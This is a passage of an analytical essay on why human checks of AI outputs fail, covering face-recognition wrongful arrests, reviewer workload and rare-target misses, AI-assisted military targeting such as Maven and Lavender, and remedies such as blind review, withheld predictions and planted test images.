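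On 17 March 2026 Zibolski defended the investigation, citing its "checks and balances". A week later he admitted that his department had overlooked steps, which he attributed to a lack of knowledge, not malice, according to KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026). He apologized to the public but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. His interim successor told A&E that the investigation "could have been more complete" but that prosecutors might refile the charges.

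Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September 2026. They replied that the arrest may have been mistaken but was lawful, and that investigators had used methods besides face recognition. According to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*, the city also acknowledged that its police had no written policy or in-house training on face recognition. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reported in December that the city had asked the court to dismiss the case.

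### The right face and the wrong man

In another Jacksonville case, the software apparently made no error. An undercover officer posing as a 13-year-old girl received two photographs from a man on a dating app. Police ran them through the Pinellas County search system, which identified the man in them, and arrested him. But the sender had copied the photographs from this man's Facebook page, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. After the arrested man posted bail, a court ordered him to live apart from his children, including an infant.

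Comparing the faces more carefully could not have prevented this arrest. A forensic examiner would have correctly confirmed the match, and anyone who knew the man would have recognized him. The police needed to find out who had sent the messages, which they might have learned from records of the phone or internet connection behind the account. The same applies to Lipps, whether the document carried her own photograph or one of somebody who looked like her.

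According to a television report cited by Biometric Update, a deputy in Richardson's case compared the surveillance footage with a fake Georgia identity card that the seller had used. If so, the comparison could show at most that the same face appeared in both, not that the face was Richardson's.

### A match that changes as people pass it on

A search result can also start to look like independent evidence because the people who pass it on leave out where it came from. Yu and Wessler, writing for the ACLU, describe this happening to Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. Someone had impersonated customers at banks in three Maryland counties and withdrawn thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent a photograph of the suspect to an email list of police and private investigators. One recipient ran a face search and sent back Williams's name.

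The bank investigator told police in the first county that face recognition software had identified Williams, but not who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties learned only that someone had "recognized" the suspect as Williams, a suspect in the first county's investigation. A detective could reasonably have concluded from this wording that another force had already found evidence against her, but the identification in all three cases came from one search by an unnamed person.

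The detectives compared the photographs themselves and thought the two women looked similar. They did not check whether Williams had been in Maryland, although her location-tagged social media posts placed her in Oklahoma. They also ignored the name on a fraudulent cheque, which might have led to someone else. Williams spent six months in jail. Yu and Wessler, who represent her side, allege that the police did not tell the court about the face search when they applied for the warrant.

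### Alvi Choudhury and the officers who met him

After a face search, police in England wrongly arrested Alvi Choudhury on 8 January 2026 for a burglary committed 100 miles away, according to *Automated facial recognition software*, published by Doughty Street Chambers, the barristers' chambers handling his claim. The arrest ended within hours because the officers sent to question him saw that he was the wrong man. It is probably the January 2026 arrest that POST links to the Police National Database, whose software gave more false positives for Asian people than for white people in tests.

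*How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, by Choudhury's solicitor, Iain Gould, gives the fullest account. Thames Valley Police compared a security camera image of the burglar with the match from the database and asked Hampshire Police to arrest Choudhury. Gould argues that the reviewing officers noticed that both men appeared to be Asian and overlooked clear differences between their faces. The database photograph was more than four years old. The officers knew, or could easily have found out, that Choudhury lived in Southampton, that the burglary had happened in Milton Keynes, and that he had no criminal convictions.

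When the interviewing officers met Choudhury, they quickly agreed that he was not the man in the image. He had spent almost 10 hours in custody. The earlier check of his appearance had failed, but it relied on an old photograph, whereas the interviewing officers could see him in person. They may also have been more willing to doubt the match than the officers who had requested his arrest. A video call before the arrest might have given police the same view of him.

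His photograph was in the database only because of an earlier wrongful arrest. That arrest exposed him to a second mistake, and would have done so even if the software's error rate had been very low.

### Why 15 known arrests are not an error rate

The ACLU knew of 14 such arrests in the United States by April 2026 and 15 by that summer. In September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, which works on police reform, put the number at 16 or more, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. These numbers are small for a technology many police forces have used for years, and a force could cite them as proof that errors are rare.

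Calculating an error rate requires a complete count of the errors and the number of cases in which they could have occurred. The list provides neither. Suppose police had made 10,000 arrests following face searches. If the 15 published wrongful arrests were the only ones, the rate would be 0.15%, but if only one in 20 became public, there would be 300, or 3%. The published cases are compatible with both rates, and with many others.

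The list is probably incomplete. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, but her case did not become public until April 2026. Christopher Gatlin's arrest in St. Louis took more than three years to become public. Both arrests had happened by 2023, but a list compiled that year would have included neither. Other suspects may never learn that a face search led police to them. Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU says police sometimes deliberately avoid making notes about their use of AI.

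The known cases also probably overrepresent people who can easily prove their innocence. Lipps, Dillon, Richardson and Kimberlee Williams all lived hundreds of miles from the crime. Somebody who lived two streets away and was home alone at the time would have no time card or distant bank transaction to show a prosecutor. If a witness also picked that person from a line-up, the false match might end in a conviction, and nobody would record the case as a wrongful arrest.

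In 2015 Jacksonville detectives arrested Willie Allen Lynch over a $50 cocaine sale after a software search on a poor photograph. The software had assigned the match low confidence, but an analyst sent officers Lynch's photograph as that of the likely seller. Lynch maintained that the match was false, and the dispute was never clearly resolved. The ACLU says in its complaint that he could not challenge the match properly because he lacked access to evidence about the system.

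The list also includes the man whose Facebook photographs somebody stole. He went to jail because of a face search, but the search found the right face. Counting him makes sense in a study of wrongful arrests, but not in a study of the software's error rate. The list does establish that such arrests have happened in many states, with several search systems, and that a visual comparison or a line-up often failed to prevent them.

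### When a reviewer's doubts go no further

A check can also fail when a reviewer doubts a match but those doubts never reach the people who act on it. West Fargo's police, who were investigating a similar fraud, had the same lead on Lipps as Fargo's police but decided they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone. FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months* reports that, according to Lipps's lawsuit, a West Fargo investigator considered her as a suspect and declined to seek a warrant.

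West Fargo's police chief, Pete Nielsen, told KVRR (*Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy*) that his department had passed along the name of a possible suspect and that the agency receiving it had to decide whether to bring charges. Fargo's detectives assumed that West Fargo had searched for more photographs than it actually did. Each department could therefore believe that the other had done the checking or would do it.

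West Fargo said in its statement that it had shared the connection to Lipps at Fargo's request, but not whether it had also shared its assessment of the evidence. If the warrant application had mentioned that another force with the same lead had declined to seek charges, the judge would have had an obvious reason to ask what additional evidence Fargo had.

Weapon detectors leave much less time to tell others that a reviewer has rejected an alert. In Baltimore County, Maryland, police held a school pupil at gunpoint after a detector mistook a crisp packet for a gun. OECD's *AI Misidentification Leads to False Arrests and Wrongful Detentions in U.S. Policing*, a short AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, covers the misidentification but not who reviewed the alert or how the police came to be sent, so we can't tell from it which safeguard failed. The failure may have been that nobody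 reviewed the image, or that a reviewer correctly rejected the alert but whoever called the police, or the officers on their way, weren't told in time.

More accurate reviewers would help much less in the second situation. Suppose a detector sends each alert to a reviewer and to school staff at the same time. Of 100 false alerts, the reviewer rejects 95, but in 10 of those cases a staff member calls the police before seeing the rejection, and nobody cancels the call. Armed officers then respond to 15 false alerts instead of 5. If the reviewer rejected 99, officers would still respond to about 11. Holding each alert until the reviewer had decided would prevent those early calls, but it would also delay the response to a real gun by the length of the review.

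## What happens when there are too many candidates to check

Holding each alert until a reviewer has decided helps only if the reviewer has time to look at it. If ten reviewers each work eight hours without a break to check 5,000 candidates, they have about 58 seconds per candidate. The forensic examiners who did so well on difficult pairs of faces spent about 26 minutes on each pair. At that pace, ten examiners would finish about 185 of the 5,000 candidates in an eight-hour day.

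### How a lower threshold uses up review time

Whoever sets the threshold also decides how many candidates the reviewers get. In the invented case below, 1,000 real targets appear each day. Ten reviewers first look at every candidate for 20 seconds, then spend the rest of the day checking some of them against outside sources, such as a new satellite photograph or a suspect's employer. Each outside check takes 10 minutes.

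| Threshold | Real targets reported | False positives | Candidates | Time for each | Candidates that get an outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 288 seconds | 447 (45%) |
| middle | 900 | 4,100 | 5,000 | 58 seconds | 313 (6%) |
| low | 950 | 9,050 | 10,000 | 29 seconds | 147 (1.5%) |
| very low | 970 | 19,030 | 20,000 | 14 seconds | 0 |

When the number of candidates rises from 1,000 to 5,000, the share that gets an outside check falls by a factor of seven, because first looks take up time that reviewers would have spent on those checks. At 14,400 candidates, first looks fill the whole day and leave no time for outside checks. Losing those checks is serious when the image itself is misleading, because outside evidence may then be the only way to expose the error, as bank records were in Angela Lipps's case.

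A lower threshold can even reduce the number of real targets that the machine and the reviewers find together. Suppose reviewers at the middle threshold recognise 90% of the real targets among the candidates, or 810. At the low threshold the machine reports 50 more real targets, but the reviewers have half as long for each candidate. If the reduced time means they recognise less than 85% of the real targets, they confirm fewer than 810. They also have more than twice as many false positives to reject. If they wrongly accept 5% of these at both thresholds, they let through about 450 at the low threshold, compared with 205 at the middle one.

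An overloaded organisation can hire more reviewers, let a queue build up, leave some candidates unexamined, or have the reviewers decide faster. Managers will notice a queue, but faster decisions are much easier to overlook because the files still show that a person approved or rejected every candidate.

### Why people miss rare targets

Lowering the threshold also makes real targets rarer among the candidates. In the table, they fall from 80% of candidates at the high threshold to 5% at the very low one. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

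In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues used artificial images of luggage to show that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that searchers in that study missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found the same effect in searches for letters, road hazards, skin lesions and tumours on mammograms.

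This happens partly because people give up sooner. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, when targets are rare, searchers look at fewer objects in each image and decide more quickly that there is no target. They also require more evidence before they report one.

This demand for evidence works like a machine's threshold. Suppose that objects are scored on how suspicious they look, with a standard deviation of 1, and that targets score 2.5 higher than harmless objects on average. A searcher who reports everything at least 1.25 above the harmless average misses about 11% of targets and raises false alarms on about the same share of harmless objects. A searcher with equally good eyesight who reports only objects at least 2 above that average misses 31% of targets and raises false alarms on 2% of harmless objects.

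If 100 of 10,000 bags contain a target, the stricter searcher misses about 20 more targets but raises about 820 fewer false alarms. The stricter standard would be sensible if all errors were equally serious, but not if the missed item is a bomb and a false alarm means opening a suitcase.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison set searches in which about half of the images contained a target against searches in which at most 30% did, usually 2–5%. When targets were rare, searchers shifted towards answering "absent" by a Hedges' g of 1.80, where 0.5 counts as a medium effect. Their ability to tell targets from harmless objects changed by 0.13, which is compatible with no change.

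The shift may be smaller than 1.80. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which can happen when journals favour striking results. Caruso and colleagues also left out more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria because they lacked the data. But the shift is large enough that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

Professional searchers also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites experiments that found this effect in trained radiologists and US airport screeners, and Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Those two rates are weaker evidence about rarity, since people can also miss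 targets that are well hidden. The comparisons between rare and common targets show that rarity itself causes misses.

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods of helping searchers find more targets, including forcing them to answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only method that raised detection was inserting bursts of images with frequent targets and telling searchers whether they had been right, but this also increased false alarms.

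### When the machine's errors are the rare thing

A reviewer checking a very accurate machine has the opposite problem, because false alerts are rare. Only 10 of the 2,077 alerts from London's live cameras in 2024–25 were false. An officer who has confirmed hundreds of true alerts in a row may require strong evidence before rejecting the next one.

Feedback can strengthen searchers' expectation that a target will be absent. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, the shift towards answering "absent" was much larger when searchers learned after every image whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues also cite an experiment by Megan Papesh and colleagues on comparing strangers' faces, in which rarity affected people's judgements only when they received feedback. When targets are rare, feedback usually confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn not to expect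 one.

This complicates the idea that reviewers need feedback. Immediate feedback may have helped people judge when to trust a classifier in the experiment on everyday objects, but it can also make reviewers less alert to rare cases. Without feedback, people who sort items one at a time may begin to include borderline items in a category when it becomes rare. A police operator who seldom sees a true match and never learns the outcome might therefore start to accept weaker matches. In search tasks, however, Caruso and colleagues point out that a lack of feedback usually removed the bias towards answering "absent" without reversing it.

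Many reviewers in hospitals, airports and police forces rarely find out whether they were right, so laboratory studies with constant feedback probably overstate how many rare targets these reviewers miss.

### Long watches and repeated false alarms

People also become less attentive the longer they keep watch. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. They reported fewer double steps after the first half hour.

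Mackworth's signals disappeared almost at once, so a moment's inattention was enough to miss one. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A radiologist whose attention lapses can look again, so the decline may be smaller in such work.

A large trial in English breast screening tested one possible remedy for this decline. Two people read each batch of mammograms, and for half of the batches the second reader read them in reverse order, so that the two would not both be tired when they reached the same woman's scan. Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reported in 2016 that reversing the order made no difference to the number of cancers found among nearly 1.2 million women. This suggests that fatigue within a batch causes few missed cancers in that setting, but the result does not apply directly to an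 operator who watches live video all night.

Frequent false alarms can teach people to ignore alerts without examining them. James Bliss and colleagues found in a 1995 experiment that most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. This is a poor way to use alarms. In the earlier example of a million faces, 31% of the 145 alerts were correct. An officer who responded to a random 31% of them would catch about 14 of the 45 wanted people and still stop about 31 innocent ones.

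The evidence from professionals is mixed. In 2009, Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined real collision warnings at US air traffic control centres and found no sign that controllers ignored more true warnings at centres with more false ones. Controllers can judge a warning quickly because they watch the aircraft on their own screens. A guard who receives 50 weapon alerts a day from distant cameras may find this harder. So there is stronger evidence for the effect of rare targets on professionals than for the effect of long watches or false alarms.

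### Five thousand targets a day

Military targeting involves many candidates, and errors can kill people. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, has written a book about Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that led to the Maven Smart System. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), she says the system now takes in more than 179 data feeds. It could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 a day afterwards.

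If the number of reviewers stayed the same, each target would get a fifth as much review time. But these figures describe how many targets the system can process, and the military strikes far fewer. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* reports the Trump administration's claim that the United States had struck 11,000 targets by about the 32nd day of the war, or roughly 340 a day on average. If the system ran near its capacity, people or software must have ruled out or postponed most candidates. How carefully people examined the rest depends on how many reviewers shared the work.

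Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic, came to trust the system, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen, though he could see little of why the system had flagged them. This may be automation bias, but one man's experience does not establish it. If nearly all the targets were real, he was right to accept nearly all of them. The army could have tested whether he was still checking by measuring how often he rejected targets that it knew to be wrong.

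The West Point cadets who resisted bad advice in Kahn and colleagues' experiment each judged only a few aircraft, so their results do not show how well they would do on the thousandth target of a shift.

The US military says that commanders always make the final decision. Manson worries that the work behind that decision now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to verify it. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. A commander who approves 300 targets in a day has to rely on other people to check them. If those people relied on the machine, the commander's approval adds little protection.

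### What remains to decide after a correct detection

Even when software detects an object correctly, somebody has to establish whether it is a lawful target. Manson told Democracy Now! that Microsoft, while working on an early version of Maven's algorithms, found finer categories too difficult and used only two, people and vehicles. Experienced analysts of drone video could tell a weapon on somebody's shoulder from a basket of groceries. Because the software only applied the label "person", they still had to make that judgement and decide whether the person was a child. Manson says the algorithms have since improved.

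*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) gives an example from the 2019 raid on the Syrian compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

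If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly recognized a vehicle, and the error was treating the people inside it as a threat. A faster detector gives commanders more such decisions to make, but finding out who is in a car takes just as long.

### The dispute over Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported claims by Israeli intelligence officers that the military had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that pace, one officer could approve strikes on 180 people an hour.

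This kind of check would be weak even if it took ten minutes, because it could reveal that the system had marked a woman by mistake, but not that it had marked the wrong man.

The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin, think the claim that each check took only seconds is probably wrong. In their view, how the military used Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

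This explanation attributes the problem to the confidence threshold rather than to the officer. When a commander lowers the threshold, the system produces more candidates, a larger share of them are wrong, and each needs a more careful check. Low thresholds and short reviews could both have occurred, perhaps in different units or at different times. A log of when officers opened and approved each recommendation would help establish how long they took, but not what they examined.

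### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. According to Military Times, UN and Iranian officials said it killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12. Reporting since then points to a failure other than AI, which many people had suspected because the US military was using Maven to select targets at great speed.

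The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside its compound. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separating the two had appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times account of what investigators found. In 2019, an analyst noticed changes at a site listed as a naval facility and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Reviewers looked at the site several more times, but nobody updated its listing in the database. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

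Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached a similar conclusion based on accounts from former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. The base was probably on a list that the United States had compiled over decades. Reviewers would normally have rechecked it in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but without comparing new satellite photographs with old ones, they would have had little reason to doubt the list.

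The New York Times, as cited by The Decoder, reported that the imagery was seven years old. If that and Amnesty's dates are both right, the wall was already visible in the reviewers' picture. They may have seen it and still accepted the building's description, since a wall inside a military area does not by itself suggest a school.

Repeated review could not make up for the missing information. Reviewers who all see the same old description will probably make the same mistake, so a fifth review adds almost nothing to the first.

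None of this reporting suggests that software misclassified a picture of the school as a naval building, so the case doesn't prove a recognition error. The reporting doesn't rule out a role for AI either. According to The Decoder, Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Software that drew on the outdated list could have raised the school's priority as a target without analysing any image of it. Albergotti argues that AI would be unlikely to make such a mistake because it can take in far more information than people. That holds only if somebody connects it to current photographs and public records, because with the old database alone it would make the same mistake.

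Lack of time on the day is not a convincing explanation either. Searching the internet for 10 minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take about 170 hours, or one working day for 21 people. The site had been on file for years, so analysts could have done most of this work before the war. The military also has an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it here. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

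Military Times cites a Politico report that in February the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut the staff of the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection by about 90%. He also cut the team that assesses civilian casualties for the command responsible for Iran from ten people to one. It is not clear from the reports whether any of these people would have checked the school.

### More strikes in Somalia

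Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm in war, has tried to estimate the effect of Maven over several years. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after the military introduced Maven there in December 2017. The counts below are as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and deaths per strike are calculated from them.

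| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths roughly tripled, mostly because there were 2.4 times as many strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 9 of 64 to a little over 30 of 153, but if the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance would produce a rise at least this large about a quarter of the time.

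US policy changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed, but his administration relaxed that rule. It also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Even without Maven, each change could have increased both the number of strikes and the risk of each one.

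The overall pattern of strikes fits this explanation. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 US air strikes in Somalia during Barack Obama's eight years as president and 219 during Trump's first four. However, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, much of the information from before 2019 came from another organisation, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Who gathered the data therefore changed during the second two-year period, which could have affected the number of deaths found.

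The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot compare strikes that used Maven with those that did not. Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, which is a fair answer to people who claim it did. But the same data are also weak evidence that Maven increased the harm from each strike. Its most likely effect was to increase the number of strikes, since its purpose was to find more targets and process them faster. With 2.4 times as many strikes, the risk to civilians from each one would have to fall by 58% to keep the total harm the same.

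### Where the saved time goes

The best defence of these systems is that they free people from slow work, such as sorting through data feeds, leaving more time for judgement. Kahn and colleagues cite a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology helps protect civilians. Manson says some of Maven's early supporters had the same hope, because they had seen the military make mistakes in earlier wars and joined the project to prevent more.

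Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in a Bloomberg interview replayed by Democracy Now! that 50 to 100 people had needed six months to plan about 1,000 targets in the second Gulf War, whereas one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks. Assuming 40-hour weeks, the time spent on each target would have fallen from between 52 and 104 hours to less than two and a half minutes. The example may leave out work that other people did, and Sankar has an interest in making the time saved look large.

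Even so, an army that accepted a much smaller saving in staff could check each target thoroughly. In an hour, an analyst could obtain a current photograph, search for schools and clinics nearby, and ask a colleague for a second opinion. Spending an hour on each of 5,000 targets a day would take 625 people working eight hours each, less than a third of the staff of the old targeting cell. If the army instead keeps 20 people and uses the saving to process more targets, those people have under two minutes for each target.

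## Ways to make the check work, and what the law requires

Extra time lets a reviewer examine a candidate properly, but it does not undo the influence of the machine's suggestion or recover a target the machine never reported. Organisations can use other remedies for these weaknesses, each of which helps with one or two of the five conditions for a working check. Some make another condition worse.

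### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

The most direct way to keep a reviewer's errors independent of the machine's is to hide the machine's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own. The MASAI trial did this only in part, hiding the software's marks but showing radiologists its risk score from the start.

When people record an answer before seeing advice, the advice can't affect that answer, but it can still affect their final one. In the aircraft experiment, the cadets and members of the public all did this, yet wrong advice still led some of them to abandon a correct answer.

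Suppose a machine misses 10 of every 100 targets, and a reviewer working alone finds 8 of those 10. Together they miss 2. If the reviewer drops 2 of those 8 finds after seeing that the machine reported nothing, they miss 4. An organisation can avoid this loss by treating the reviewer's first answer as final and sending every disagreement to another reviewer, who does not know which answer came from the machine.

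This method is labour-intensive, because someone has to read every item in full without help. It also works poorly for face searches, because an operator who receives a list of candidates already knows that the software chose them. A police force can at least hide the scores and shuffle the list, so that the software's top-ranked candidate does not stand out.

### Withholding predictions that may be wrong

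A system can also withhold its answer when that answer is likely to mislead. Developers usually estimate the benefit by simulation, assuming that people who get no prediction decide as they would if there were no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption on 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure.

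The clinicians read real patients' records, including a chest X-ray, and decided whether to treat each of three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Each clinician handled three patients without AI and then six with it. Half of the clinicians saw an AI score for every condition, while the rest saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the AI's wrong predictions. The table covers only the AI's wrong predictions and a few correct ones that the researchers withheld to imitate an imperfect system.

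| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False positives (treating a condition the patient did not have) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| False negatives (not treating a condition the patient had) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the AI's predictions removed almost all of the additional false positives but none of the additional false negatives. Clinicians left as many sick patients untreated when the AI gave no prediction as when it gave a wrong one. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error, and in respiratory failure a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

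The clinicians may have thought a missing score meant that the AI had found nothing, although they had to tick a box confirming that it did not. The conditions with visible scores may also have come to mind more easily than the others. Either effect would resemble what happened to the radiologists who overlooked tumours that the software had left unmarked. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a conservation task in which withholding did reduce the harm. In that experiment, the AI showed either everything or nothing about a case. So it may be safer to withhold the whole output for a case than to withhold only some of the scores.

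Experience with AI tools might help too. False negatives rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used one and by only 2 among those who had. But the experienced group contained more doctors and older people, and the study was too small to compare the groups reliably. All the clinicians did the cases without AI first, so tiredness could have contributed to the later errors.

Real systems would probably do worse than this one. Jabbour and colleagues used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. A hospital's software would have to rely on its own uncertainty estimates, so it would still show wrong predictions made with high confidence. The Air Force's overconfident targeting system, for example, would have withheld very little.

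### Sending each case to whoever does better

An organisation can divide cases between the machine and a person instead of giving every case to both. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) developed a way to choose the division from measured performance. They tested it on written statements that people judged true or false, not on images. Agarwal and Moehring also led the earlier experiment in which radiologists gave too little weight to an AI's predictions.

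Let x be the AI's calibrated probability that a statement is true. If the AI decides alone, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Let V(x) be how often people are right when they see x. The organisation measures V on cases with known answers and applies this rule:

- if the larger of x and 1 − x is greater than V(x), the AI decides
- otherwise, a person decides

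To estimate V, the researchers had 1,501 people online judge 30 statements each, with probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the AI was completely unsure (x = 50%), people were right 62% of the time. When x was about 81%, they were right 79% of the time and would have done slightly better by always agreeing with the AI. People did better than the AI only when x was between 33% and 69%.

A second experiment tested the resulting rule against other arrangements. The times are averages over all statements, including those that no person saw.

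| Arrangement | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides everything (calculated) | 73.3% | none |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

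Dividing the cases gave the best results with less than half of the human work. Showing people the AI's probability on the cases they received made almost no difference. The researchers also calculated that the best possible way to combine each person's own estimate with the AI's on every statement would have been right 75.3% of the time, so collecting everybody's judgement would have added very little to a good division of the cases.

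Letting the AI decide the cases it is confident about gives reviewers more time for each remaining case. If reviewers don't see the AI's probability, it also makes their errors more independent of the AI's. But it breaks the condition that a person must be able to catch the AI's errors, because nobody sees the cases the AI decides. If the AI is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar kind of image, reviewers won't see those errors. MASAI avoided this by having at least one radiologist read every scan, which took more labour than fully automating the low-risk group would have.

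The rule also counts all errors equally. If an AI puts the chance of a tumour at 24% and answers "no tumour", it is right 76% of the time, but no clinic would send those patients home without a closer look. A hospital would have to give misses more weight, which would send many more low-probability cases to human reviewers.

The best division of work between people and the AI also changes as the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the best division would still give people a substantial share of the statements, but it would be only negligibly better than leaving everything to the AI. An organisation therefore has to measure performance again whenever it changes the model.

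Some laws and policies require a person to decide every case. When people decided every case, those who saw the AI's probability were right 3.4 percentage points more often than those who did not. A display with three levels, like a traffic light, worked just as well, with people right 72.5% of the time.

### Warnings and explanations

Warning reviewers that the machine makes mistakes takes almost no effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists helping users form accurate expectations of a system as one potential remedy for automation bias. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested warnings.

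Participants without medical training classified pictures of invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong on 10, all of which had the same 60%/40% mix of cells. The table shows how often participants misclassified those 10 samples while the AI was on.

| Experiment and warning | No warning | Warning | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
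| 1: "20% of the recommendations are wrong" | 29% | 13% | not tested |
| 1: "80% of the recommendations are correct" | 29% | 20% | not tested |
| 2: a general statement that AI can be biased and make mistakes | about 30% | 17% | not tested |
| 3: the same general statement | 35% | 32% | 4% |

The first two experiments suggest that a warning can roughly halve the harm, but the third showed no clear benefit while the AI was on. In that experiment, people who made almost no errors when working alone got a third of these samples wrong with the AI's help, whether or not they had read the warning.

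Not knowing that the AI could be wrong doesn't seem to have been the main problem. In the first experiment, participants who received no warning estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%. In the third experiment, more than 80% of participants with AI said they had noticed errors. A reviewer can know that about one recommendation in six is wrong without knowing which ones are.

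In the third experiment, the warning did reduce the errors that people had learned from the AI and kept making after the researchers switched it off. People who had used the AI without a warning misclassified 24% of the difficult samples, compared with 15% of those who had been warned and 6% of people who had never had the AI. A reviewer who has worked with a flawed system for months may therefore be a poor independent judge, even on cases where the system gives no advice.

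Explanations of the machine's answer are meant to help reviewers recognise its errors. Vicente and Matute cite some studies in which explanations reduced excessive reliance on AI and others in which they increased it. The pooled analysis of 106 experiments found no significant effect on average. An explanation from a vision-language model may be even less useful, because it can be a mirage.

### Planting images with known answers

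Airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener learns afterwards whether they caught it. This lets the airport continually measure how many threats its screeners recognise under normal working conditions. A police force could do the same by mixing known wrong candidates into face searches, and an army could plant targets it knows are civilian.

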